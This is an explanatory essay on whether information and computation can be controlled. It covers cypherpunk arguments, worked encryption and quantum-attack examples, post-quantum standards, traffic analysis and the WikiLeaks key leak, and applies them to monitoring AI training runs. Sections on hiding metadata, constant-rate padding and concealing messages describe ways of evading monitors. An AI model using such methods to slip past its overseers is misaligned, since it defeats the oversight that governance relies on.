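# Can Information Be Perfectly Controlled? Encryption, Light-Speed Networks and the Monitoring of Computation

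## What is the claim that information cannot be controlled?

Information control is the attempt by a government, company or other body to decide who may hold, read, pass on or use a piece of information. Censorship, copyright, official secrecy and export rules on technical data are all forms of it. Since the 1980s, programmers, writers and activists have argued that digital networks make such control impossible, because a copy costs almost nothing, it can cross the world in a fraction of a second, and encryption (scrambling that only the holder of a secret number can undo) keeps everyone else from reading it. More recently, some researchers have proposed that governments, alone or by treaty, monitor the large computations that produce advanced artificial intelligence. A common reply is that computing is just the handling of information, so a body that cannot control information cannot monitor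 computing either.

### What "control" can mean

"Controlling" information can mean four different tasks, and people who call control impossible often shift from one to another. An authority may want to stop people from copying information, as a film studio does when it puts copy protection on a disc. It may want to stop people from reading it, as a general does when sending orders in cipher on the assumption that the enemy will get a copy. It may want to recall information after a leak, which means finding and destroying every copy. Or it may want to know what somebody is computing, for instance whether a data centre (a building full of networked computers) is training an AI model or forecasting the weather. Success or failure at one of these tasks implies little about the rest. An enemy who intercepts the general's orders has a complete copy but cannot read it. A power company can tell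 from the meter that a factory has started a night shift without seeing the factory's order book.

The degree of control also matters. Perfect control would prevent or detect every unauthorised copy, message or computation. Under sufficient control, violations still happen, but they are too small, slow or risky to defeat the purpose of the rule. Central banks, for example, have never had perfect control over banknotes. Forgers pass some false ones every year, but money still works because the forgeries are few.

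The gap between the two standards depends on how much harm a single violation can do. The gap is very small for a missile's launch code, since one copy in the wrong hands may be enough to cause a disaster. It may be wide for a limit on the size of AI training runs, because a company that exceeds the limit once by a few per cent has broken the rule but probably added little to the danger. Proposals to monitor everyone all the time aim for near-perfect control, which most regulation has never attempted.

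### Cheap copies and fast cables

The slogan "information wants to be free" comes from Stewart Brand, who helped organise the first Hackers Conference in 1984. According to Fortune's *information wants to be free and expensive* (2009), he was answering Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who thought it a shame that companies shelve products and then refuse the rights to the engineers who developed them. In Long Now's *The history of "information wants to be free"*, Brand says that information "wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable", but also wants to be free, because distributing it costs less all the time. In a 1987 book he called it "too cheap to meter" and added that the tension between the two would not go away. His original remark was about prices, and people kept only half of it when they turned it into a slogan.

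He was right about the cost, since copying a file takes only a little electricity and storage space. Copying also leaves the original where it was, so a theft of data can go unnoticed for months.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in empty space, but glass slows it by about a third, to about 200 km per millisecond in an optical fibre. The farthest point on the Earth's surface is half a circumference away, about 20,000 km, so a signal through fibre would take 20,000 ÷ 200 = 100 milliseconds to get there. Real cables don't follow the shortest route and network equipment adds delay, so actual times are longer, though still well under a second.

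The first bit arrives within about 100 milliseconds, but a long file takes longer to send in full. A secret number of 256 bits, or a paragraph of text, arrives almost all at once, while a file of 200 gigabytes contains 1.6 × 10¹² bits and takes about 27 minutes at one gigabit per second. Courts do not act within 27 minutes, so the extra time does not help an authority that hears of the leak afterwards, though it is very useful to a guard who is already watching the connection.

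The other slogan of the period is about the network: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." Elmer-Dewitt's *First Nation in Cyberspace*, published in Time magazine in December 1993, credited it to John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. O'Toole's *Quote* (2021) traced it three months further back, to a book by the critic Howard Rheingold that also credits Gilmore. Another message in the *Quote* thread reproduces an exchange in which Rheingold said that Gilmore later denied being the source. But in a 2007 interview, Giganews' *John Gilmore*, Gilmore claimed the line, with "treats" for "interprets", and explained what he had meant by it.

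He had been talking about Usenet, a system of discussion groups whose servers passed articles on to one another. If a server takes in three feeds and one of them censors an article, the article still arrives through the other two. A full disk or a power failure at one feed has the same effect as a censor, so the extra feeds that protect against accidents also protect against censorship. If each of *k* feeds blocks an article with probability *p*, independently of the others, the article gets through with probability 1 − *p*ᵏ. When *p* is 0.9, the article gets through 27 per cent of the time with three feeds and 65 per cent with ten.

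This arithmetic assumes that the feeds are independent, so it does not apply to an authority that can give the same order to all of them. *Censorship and Global Cyberculture*, a book chapter that opens with Gilmore's line, cites the scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu for cases in which censors succeeded. Gilmore himself compared Usenet to the work of Paul Baran, who in 1964 designed a network to survive a nuclear attack. As Elmer-Dewitt describes it, Baran's design had no hub, and the computers re-sent whatever went missing. This makes a network hard to destroy but does not hide its machines from someone who wants to find them.

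### Keys, signatures and hashes

Fast, plentiful copying makes information harder to censor but easier to intercept, since each copy gives an eavesdropper another chance. The claim that information cannot be controlled therefore depends on cryptography when it is applied to surveillance.

A cipher uses a key, which is a short secret number, to turn the readable form of a message, called plaintext, into ciphertext that looks like random noise. Anyone with the key can turn the ciphertext back into plaintext. The workings of the standard ciphers are public, so secrecy depends on the key alone. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys a guesser may have to try but adds almost no work for people who have the key.

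For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages needed the same key in advance, so they had to meet or trust a courier. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976, removes that need. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which decrypts those messages. In RSA, the best-known scheme, the public key contains the product of two prime numbers, and working out the private key requires knowing those primes. For example, with the primes 3 and 11, the public key can be the pair 33 and 3, and the private key 7. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The recipient computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. It is easy to factor 33 into 3 × 11 and so find the private key. But real keys use products of about 600 digits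 or more, and nobody has published a way to factor those on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

The same pair of keys can also sign a message. To sign the number 4, the owner of the private key computes 4⁷, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 16, along with the 4. Anybody can check that 16³ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, and with keys of realistic size only the owner could have produced the 16. In practice people sign a hash of the message. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, often of 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to find two files that share one. A laboratory could therefore hand over the hash of a file today and the file itself next year, and the recipient could verify that nobody had altered it in between. Cryptographers call this a hash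 commitment. Signatures and hashes let one party prove something to another that distrusts it, but don't conceal anything by themselves, so they are as useful to inspectors as to smugglers.

### From the cypherpunks to Assange

Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, drew the political conclusion in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992), which he first circulated in 1988. He predicted that within ten years faster machines would make anonymous, untraceable dealing "essentially unstoppable". He expected governments to object on grounds of crime and national security, and granted that many of their objections would be valid. He also thought that encryption would make secrets harder to keep, because a leaker could sell them without giving a name. His prediction implies that encryption would take away the state's power to read its citizens' messages and to stop people from copying the state's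 own messages.

In 1992, Gilmore, May and the programmer Eric Hughes founded the Cypherpunks, a mailing list and group of hackers who wanted everybody to have strong encryption. *Cypherpunk*, an encyclopaedia entry on the movement, quotes Gilmore as saying the year before that he wanted a guarantee of privacy "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". The group formed in the middle of a long quarrel with the US government over the legal status of encryption, which Alexander (2013), in *The Second Great Crypto War*, counts as a victory for the cryptographers.

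May's *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* (December 1994) came close to the modern form of the argument. May argued that data crosses borders by telephone line, cable, fibre and satellite, and on millions of diskettes, so stopping it there is "less than hopeless". He added that strong encryption "essentially cannot be broken with all the computing power in the universe", and that regulating the network is an "utter impossibility" because it has entry points in more than a hundred nations, "with millions of machines".

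In the paper's most careful analysis, which people seldom quote, May divides a network into nodes (the machines) and links (the connections between them). He calls a node or link transparent if outsiders can see into it. If a government forces every link to be transparent but leaves the nodes alone, May says, it gains nothing, because people can encrypt messages on their own machines before sending them. Private communication survives unless nearly all the nodes and links are transparent, including those abroad. This is a strong claim about messages, and it also implies that anyone who wants control should target the machines, as May recognized. He wrote that only "draconian steps to limit access to computers and communications channels" could make much difference, and he thought that no country could accept the consequences of cutting itself off from the network.

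Even people on the mailing list disagreed about how much followed from this. In January 1996 an anonymous contributor proposed a "weak cryptoanarchy", in which encryption lets groups deal with each other beyond the reach of force while governments carry on as before. May replied in *Re: weak cryptoanarchy* (1996) that his paper had anticipated the point, although his signature line made the stronger claim that national borders "aren't even speed bumps on the information superhighway". Three days later the law professor Michael Froomkin presented *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage* (1996) at a Harvard symposium. In it he called claims that the net would seriously undermine income tax "vastly overstated", at least in the medium term. The weak version is much easier to defend, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to show that a regulator must fail, because it leaves governments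 with most of their powers.

In his introduction to *Cypherpunks*, a book of conversations with three fellow activists, WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange (2012) wrote, "It is easier to encrypt information than it is to decrypt it," and "No amount of coercive force will ever solve a math problem." Both sentences are true with qualifications. The first holds for decrypting without the key, since anyone who has the key can decrypt easily. The second is true of the math problem itself, but force may make a person who knows the answer reveal it. Assange knew this. He and Ralf Weinmann had worked on Rubberhose, an encrypted file system. Jacob Appelbaum, another speaker in the book, recalls that they had in mind regimes that torture people for a passphrase, so they made it possible for a victim to give up different ones.

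In the rest of the introduction, Assange warns how well control works. He describes states intercepting billions of communications a day on fibre-optic lines and around satellite ground stations, and he fears a world in which only "the most skilled individuals" can escape them. In the conversations he adds that servers cluster in a few huge buildings because clustering is cheaper, and that the US National Security Agency places some of its collection points there. He thinks that states are winning and that only encryption might stop them, so citing him for the view that states are powerless over networks gets his position nearly backwards.

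### Training, weights and FLOP

These writers were concerned with messages, money and documents, so applying their claim to AI requires a few more terms. A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and whoever has the weights can run the model. During training, a program produces the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output fits a huge collection of examples. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. People measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

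By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in real use. One H100 would need about 475 years to train the model, and ten thousand would need about 17 days. At two bytes per weight, the finished model fills 200 gigabytes. This is the file from the earlier example, which takes 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. The old slogans fit copying the weights very well, but it is much less clear that they fit training the model.

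### The argument in numbered steps

Put as strongly as its defenders would like, the argument against monitoring runs as follows.

1. Copies of information spread faster than any authority can act to stop them.
2. Nobody can read encrypted content without the key.
3. To monitor a computation, an authority has to read its content.
4. Computers are everywhere, in numbers too large for any authority to find and inspect them all.

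Therefore, no regime can monitor all computation.

The claim combines two arguments. The first is that monitoring means reading and encryption prevents reading, so anyone who can keep a computation encrypted escapes monitoring, however many computers there are in the world. The second is that nobody can monitor a computer that nobody has found, whether or not its owner encrypts anything. To answer both, a monitoring body must be able to learn enough about a computation without reading everything in it, and to find the computers that matter. The speed of copying doesn't directly support the conclusion, but it makes failures permanent. Once a thief has spread a set of weights, the authorities may never get it back, and can then control only the hardware that could run it.

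The premises also rest on different kinds of support. Physics allows a copy to cross the world in a tenth of a second, and no law will change that. But whether authorities will act too late, as the argument requires, is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on who held the original and how well they guarded it. The speed of light has no bearing on whether anybody gets the chance to send a copy.

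The premise about encryption is mathematical. One kind of cipher has a proof of secrecy, but the ciphers in daily use rely on problems that nobody is known to have solved. The phrase "without the key" also raises the empirical question of whether someone else can get the key, since keys are kept on devices and in people's memories.

The claim that monitoring requires reading is also empirical. It depends on how much someone can learn about a working computer without seeing its data, and it looks like the weakest of the four claims. May and Assange's argument about messages does not establish it. Someone monitoring messages usually wants their content, but an inspector of AI training may only need to know that a very large training run is under way, and the example of the power company and the factory suggests that outsiders can sometimes learn this kind of thing. Also, a processor ordinarily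 has to work on decrypted data (there are special schemes that avoid this), so encrypting a file on its way to a computer does not automatically protect the computation.

The last premise, that computers are everywhere, is empirical and vague. It is plainly true of phones and laptops. But a laptop that managed 10¹² FLOP a second would need about 190,000 years for the training run described above, so the premise supports the claim only if it holds for computers in the quantities that such a run requires. Whether it does depends on chips, buildings and power supplies rather than the number of phones.

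Finally, the conclusion contains the word "all", which makes it weaker than the claim that an AI treaty would fail. People who use the argument against a treaty usually want that stronger claim, so they also need to assume that a regime which misses anything achieves nothing. This assumption is false for preventing the counterfeiting of banknotes, but close to true for keeping launch codes secret. Whether it holds for an AI treaty depends on how much harm somebody could do with a computation small enough, or hidden well enough, for the inspectors to miss.

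## What can an observer without the key learn?

How well encryption hides the content of a message depends on the cipher and the length of the key. But someone who taps an encrypted line and can't read the messages may still find out who is talking to whom, when, and how much they send.

### Perfect secrecy and its price

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out in the 1940s what it would mean for a cipher to give nothing away. According to the course text *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a memorandum with his theory circulated in September 1945 among a few researchers with security clearance, and the public version followed in 1949. His definition does not mention computers or effort. Suppose an eavesdropper thinks, before intercepting anything, that there is a 70 per cent chance that a general's next order will be to attack. A cipher has perfect secrecy if the sight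 of the ciphertext leaves that estimate exactly where it was, whatever the message and whatever the ciphertext. In symbols,

P(M | C) = P(M)

where P(M) is the probability of message M beforehand, and P(M | C) is its probability once the eavesdropper has seen ciphertext C.

The one-time pad meets this definition. The two parties share a key in advance, a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender compares the message with the key bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101. The recipient compares 1101 with 0110 in the same way and gets 1011 back.

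An eavesdropper who has the ciphertext 1101 can try all 16 possible keys, and will get each of the 16 possible messages exactly once. For example, the key 1101 gives 0000, and the key 0010 gives 1111. Since every key is equally likely, the chance of seeing 1101 was 1/16 whatever the message. By Bayes' rule, the eavesdropper's prior probability of 0.7 becomes 0.7 × 1/16 ÷ 1/16, which is still 0.7. A faster computer would not help, because even trying every key gives no information about the message.

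Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Under perfect secrecy, an observer who sees a ciphertext cannot rule out any message that was possible before, so for each of those messages some key must turn it into that ciphertext. Each key decrypts the ciphertext to only one message, so different messages need different keys, and there must be at least as many keys as messages. There are 2ⁿ possible messages of *n* bits, so the key needs at least *n* bits.

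To send the 200-gigabyte file of model weights from the earlier example under a one-time pad, the sender and receiver would first need identical copies of 200 gigabytes of random bits. Somebody would have to deliver these bits securely, and the two parties could use them only once. If the sender encrypts a second message, 0011, with the old key 0110, the ciphertext is 0101. An eavesdropper who compares the two ciphertexts bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ, gets 1000. The key cancels out, so this result shows that the two messages differ only in the first bit. When the messages are long texts in a known language, such a comparison is often enough to reconstruct both.

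### Keys shorter than the message

The ciphers in phones and browsers use a key of 128 or 256 bits to protect gigabytes of data, so they fail Shannon's test by a wide margin. Shannon also showed how to estimate the amount of ciphertext that determines the key. A string of random letters carries about 4.7 bits of information per letter. English carries perhaps 1.5, because its letters are partly predictable, and the difference of 3.2 bits lets a reader recognise a correct decryption. Dividing the 128 bits of a key by 3.2 gives 40, so once an eavesdropper has about 40 letters of encrypted English, probably only one key yields a sensible text. The ciphertext then holds, in Shannon's sense, all the information in the message, and the sender is protected only by the time it would take to find the key.

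In the textbook *Cryptography*, Stinson (1995) defines a system as computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least *N* operations, where *N* is some very large number. For a 128-bit key, there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. If an attacker had a billion machines that each tested a billion keys per second, trying them all would take about 11 trillion years. On average, the attacker would find the key halfway through, after about 400 times the present age of the universe. A sensible attacker will instead try to get the key another way, such as with a court order or by breaking into someone's phone.

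The weak point of this calculation is the word "best" in the definition. No published method breaks the standard ciphers much faster than trying keys, but nobody has proved that no such method exists. If every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, finding a key would be quick too, since a guessed key is easy to check. So a proof that any short-key cipher is secure would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. Assange's claim that encrypting is easier than decrypting is therefore a conjecture about practical ciphers, though decades of failed attacks by highly motivated people are good evidence for it.

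### Agreeing on a key over a tapped line

Two strangers still have to agree on the 128-bit key, and an eavesdropper may have been listening from the start. Diffie and Hellman's solution uses remainders, as RSA does. The two people, traditionally called Alice and Bob, first agree openly on a prime number, here 23, and a base, here 5.

1. Alice picks a secret number, 6. She computes 5⁶ = 15,625, divides by 23, and sends Bob the remainder, 8.
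2. Bob picks a secret number, 15. He divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 19.
3. Alice raises Bob's 19 to her secret power, 6, divides by 23 and gets the remainder 2.
4. Bob raises Alice's 8 to his secret power, 15, divides by 23 and also gets 2.

They agree because both have computed the remainder of 5 raised to the power 6 × 15. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, and has no obvious way of combining them to get 2. Multiplying 8 by 19, for example, gives a remainder of 14, which corresponds to 5 to the power 6 + 15 instead. The eavesdropper has to recover one of the secret exponents, for example by finding which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8. With a prime as small as 23, this takes six tries. With a prime of 600 digits or more, no published method for ordinary computers finishes in a useful time, though here again there is no proof that none exists.

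The protection holds against someone who only listens. An attacker who can alter the traffic could run one exchange with Alice while pretending to be Bob and another with Bob while pretending to be Alice, then read each message and pass it along. Real systems prevent this by having at least one side sign its number. They also usually pick fresh secrets for each connection and delete them afterwards, so someone who later steals the device does not find the old keys on it.

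May was right that a government gains little by monitoring network links but not the computers they connect. Two people who have never met can have their computers set up a private channel in a fraction of a second, even if the cable's owner sees everything they send.

### What a quantum computer would break

In 1994, the year May called strong encryption essentially unbreakable, Peter Shor of Bell Labs published a fast way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer, a machine that was then hypothetical. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. For a few kinds of problem, such as finding how soon a sequence repeats, it needs far fewer steps than an ordinary computer.

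The period of such a sequence can be used to find the prime factors of a number, such as the 33 in the earlier RSA example. Dividing the successive powers of 5 by 33 leaves the remainders 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 10. The remainder halfway through the period is 23. The numbers just below and above 23 are 22, which shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24, which shares the factor 3. Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another. For a number of 600 digits, an ordinary computer would never reach the end of the sequence, but Shor's method finds the period without writing the sequence out. A variant recovers the secret exponents in a Diffie-Hellman exchange.

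Ordinary ciphers with a shared key have no such repeating sequence to exploit. Lov Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method against them, searches *N* keys in roughly √*N* steps, so a 128-bit key takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, which have to run one after another. At a billion steps per second, the search would take nearly 600 years, and a hundred machines sharing the work would make it only ten times faster. A 256-bit key puts the search out of reach again. Much of the world follows the cryptographic standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST believes that its approved shared-key methods with at least 128 bits of security meet at least the lowest of its five categories of quantum resistance.

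The damage would therefore fall on key agreement and signatures. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that could break them, but estimates of the size required have dropped. Farkas (2026), in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*, describes a preprint's estimate that 22,593 "cat qubits", which suppress one common type of error, could break 2,048-bit RSA in 3.14 days. Earlier estimates were 20 million qubits in 2019 and just under a million in 2025, but those assumed other kinds of qubit, so the drop partly reflects a change of hardware. The new figure has not been peer reviewed.

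An eavesdropper can store Alice's 8, Bob's 19 and the ciphertext that follows, then decrypt the ciphertext once a quantum computer can find the exponents. This is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later". A medical record sent in 2026 that should stay private for 25 years is safe only if nobody who stored a copy has such a computer before 2051. The practice threatens long-lived secrets but offers little to a body that monitors computing, because an inspector who wants to stop an AI training run needs to know about it while it is still running.

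### Post-quantum standards in 2026

The remedy is to base key agreement and signatures on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. NIST published its first three standards of this kind in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties establish a shared key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A common form of the problem is to solve a long list of equations in several hundred unknowns, where each right-hand side is off by a small random amount. The usual method of adding and subtracting equations works when they are exact, but here it also combines the errors, which soon become too large to recover the answer.

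Replacing the old methods is slow. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's plan. NIST will deprecate the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). Between those dates, an organisation may keep using them if it has weighed the risk. The most sensitive US federal systems must change their key agreement by the end of 2030 and their signatures by the end of 2031. British guidance sets target dates of 2028 for plans, 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for everything (Biometric Update, *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*). Past changes of this sort took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard, which would put the end of this one between 2034 and 2044.

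Some systems already use post-quantum encryption. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Pushes Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Across Critical Sectors*, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, said in September 2026 that Google uses ML-KEM in Chrome and that IBM and Amazon have protected portions of their infrastructure and cloud services. He was promoting the standards at the time and gave no figure for how much of the world's traffic they cover.

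The first serious scare over the standards came two months later, on 30 November, when the AI company Anthropic released four papers with results from an unreleased Claude model. The results included a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, had seen a draft. It concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that against the actual standards the new attack "requires vastly more computation than the best previously known attacks", which are themselves far from feasible. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also concluded that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

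An attack that is slower than older ones at current key sizes can still matter if the number of steps it takes grows more slowly as keys get bigger. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2 to the power *n*/10 steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)². At *n* = 256, the old attack needs about 2²⁶ steps and the new one 2⁶⁴. At *n* = 4,096, the old attack needs about 2⁴¹⁰ steps and the new one 2¹⁴⁴. The number of steps in Anthropic's algorithm grows in this second way. The algorithm is faster than older attacks only at sizes far larger than anybody uses, but it means that making keys longer would add less security than cryptographers had believed.

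The algorithm exploits a regular pattern that designers built into these lattices to keep keys small. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in patterned lattices, while the other three papers raise its confidence in lattices without the pattern. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will ever extend to the real standards. It still recommends continuing the transition, since a much smaller quantum computer would break the methods now in use.

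CIRG also recommends hybrid connections, which combine keys from two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. NIST chose HQC in 2025 as a backup to ML-KEM and advanced nine candidates for new signature standards in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*. At least one of those candidates, another lattice scheme called HAWK, has since left the competition after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on it, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*

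An unproved assumption behind HAWK failed before anyone depended on the scheme. The standards in use have so far survived the same scrutiny. A monitoring body would be unwise to plan on reading well-encrypted traffic, but someone who needs a secret to last thirty years has less assurance than the 11-trillion-year figure suggests.

### What encryption leaves in view

Even the one-time pad hides only the content of a message. An observer can still see that Alice sent Bob something on Tuesday night, and how long it was. Each packet of data carries the addresses of its two endpoints in readable form so that the network can deliver it. Whoever runs the cable can read those addresses, note the time and count the bytes. On most web connections, the opening message also reveals the name of the site, unless both sides use a newer extension that encrypts it. This information is called metadata, and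 drawing conclusions from it is called traffic analysis.

A guard can learn a lot from the volume of traffic alone. Encryption barely changes the length of a file, so a guard who can't decrypt any of the data can still see that a machine that normally sends a few megabytes an hour has started sending many gigabytes.

An observer can learn more from finer patterns, such as the sizes and timings of individual packets. Chatbots send their answers piece by piece while still producing them, and a listener can record the length and arrival time of each encrypted piece. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this reveals the subject of a conversation. They sent 28 language models roughly 100 differently worded questions on the legality of money laundering, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to pick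 out the ones about money laundering using only packet sizes and timings.

Sensitive conversations are hard to pick out because they are rare. If one in 10,000 is about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags just 1 per cent of the rest raises about 100 false alarms for every real case. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that at this ratio, for many of the models, a classifier with a high enough threshold could catch 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms. The estimate applies to one topic and a classifier trained on the same model. Some providers responded to the attack by adding filler of random length to their replies. The defences the researchers tested weakened the attack but did not stop it.

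Attacks that identify websites from encrypted traffic tend to be less accurate outside the laboratory. The Tor network passes a user's traffic through three relays so that no single relay can reveal both who is browsing and what site they are visiting. Sirinam, Imani and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Fingerprinting*, trained a neural network on recorded visits to 95 websites over Tor, and it identified the right site from the traffic pattern about 98 per cent of the time. In their main test, though, the researchers' own software made the visits, and only to those 95 sites. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, used traffic from real Tor users instead. Accuracy was above 95 per cent when the observer was watching for 5 popular sites and fell below 80 per cent with 25. They concluded that the attack is probably practical only against a short list of sites.

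Traffic analysis works best for an observer who has a narrow question and knows what the answer would look like. Someone who wants to know which of a billion people is reading which of a billion pages will mostly get noise. Checking whether a building is sending out far more data than it did last week is much easier, and metadata works well for it.

People can hide their metadata, but the methods have drawbacks. Relays such as Tor's conceal who is talking to whom but slow the connection. To hide volume and timing completely, a sender has to transmit at a constant rate around the clock, filling the gaps with dummy data. On a one-gigabit line that is 10.8 terabytes a day, 54 times the size of the 200-gigabyte file. A company with something valuable to hide may be able to afford this, but a line that is always full of random-looking data is conspicuous, and some governments block encrypted traffic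 that they can't identify. A sender can also hide a message inside innocent data, in which case an observer may not realise that there is anything to decrypt.

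## Who can control the keys?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in France, published two articles on military ciphers. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, by Gantmann and Akhawe, gives an English version of his six requirements for a good system. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy can capture it without causing trouble. An army will sooner or later lose a cipher machine, and if only the key is secret, it can change the key instead of replacing every machine it owns. Fabien Petitcolas, who put the original articles online, notes that designers need not publish their method, but they must design it as if the opponent already knew it.

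Encryption greatly reduces the amount of information that somebody has to guard. If a company encrypts a 200-gigabyte file of model weights with a 256-bit key, it could leave the file on a public server and guard only the 32 bytes of the key. A key that short can be stored in a tamper-resistant chip or memorized as a phrase. It is also much easier to steal than 200 gigabytes, because a thief can copy it by hand.

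### A passphrase in a book

In 2010 Julian Assange agreed to let David Leigh, a Guardian journalist, see about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. According to *Leak at WikiLeaks*, Stöcker's (2011) account for Der Spiegel, Assange put an encrypted file on a server, wrote most of the passphrase on a slip of paper and told Leigh to remember the missing word. The full passphrase, quoted in *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published* (Schneier, 2011), has 58 characters. The Register (2011) gave the file's size as 1.73 gigabytes, about 30 million times the size of the passphrase.

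Assange left the encrypted file in a hidden folder. When his German spokesman, Daniel Domscheit-Berg, left WikiLeaks, he took data that included the folder, apparently without knowing what was in it. Supporters who feared that the site would go down then shared the data over BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass it on to others. Presumably thousands of people had the encrypted cables on their hard drives without knowing it. Leigh's book on WikiLeaks came out in early 2011 and included the complete passphrase. For about half a year, the file and its key were both public, but hardly anyone connected them. Then, during a feud between Assange and Domscheit-Berg, somebody told a German newspaper where to look. The paper published hints, and within days anyone with a little skill could read the names of American informants in Iran, China and Afghanistan.

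Leigh told Associated Press (2011) that the passphrase had been "obsolete and harmless" by the time he printed it, because Assange had said the site would expire within hours. The cryptographer Matt Blaze explains the mistake in *Wikileaking a Cryptography Lesson*. Changing a login password makes the old one useless to a thief, because the computer now checks for the new one, but a decryption key keeps working on every copy of the old ciphertext. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents must be able to change the key, and Gantmann and Akhawe complain that people often forget this requirement. WikiLeaks could choose new keys for new files but could not change the key to a file already on other people's computers.

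The risk of a strong key leaking depends mostly on how many people hold it, since a longer passphrase does not stop a holder from giving it away. If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of doing so, the chance of a leak within a year is 1 per cent with one holder and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent, with 50.

### A key sent into space

Long before this, Assange had looked for a way to make a message readable at a fixed time and no earlier, whatever anyone did in between, Brunton reports in *Keyspace*. One of his ideas was to publish the message encrypted, broadcast the key towards "distant astral bodies", and wait for the reflection. The speed of light, which helps the leaker in the argument against control, here delays the disclosure.

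For a delay of one day, the signal must travel for 12 hours each way, so the reflecting body must be about 13 billion kilometres away, nearly three times as far as Neptune. The echo from a solid object weakens with the fourth power of the object's distance, so doubling the delay leaves one-sixteenth of the signal. The scheme also fails if somebody records the outgoing broadcast or the sender keeps a copy of the key. Another of Assange's ideas was to use a mathematical problem that computers would not be fast enough to solve until the chosen date. He admitted that nobody could predict computer speeds well enough to do this over the longer term.

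In July 2010, WikiLeaks posted a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted file called "insurance". Brunton presumes it was a threat that supporters would receive the key if something happened to Assange or the organisation. Anyone could download the file, but WikiLeaks still controlled access to its contents. One person can therefore decide whether anybody reads a piece of information, even after it has been copied everywhere.

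### Export controls on encryption

The US government tried for decades to limit which ciphers people could get. Until 1996 it classed encryption products as munitions. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history that sides with opponents of these rules, explains that in 1994 the government refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A machine that tests a billion keys per second can try them all in about 18 minutes, but would need more than two years for a 56-bit key. Software with 40-bit keys could therefore keep out a colleague but not the National Security Agency (NSA). Some companies could not afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one to Americans as well.

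American export rules were hard to apply to encryption software because its source code is also text. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. The department allowed the book but not the disk. Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files, in 1991. People uploaded it only to American sites, but foreigners soon had it, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years without charging him. Volunteers in Europe later scanned PGP's source code from printed books, which the rules let anyone export.

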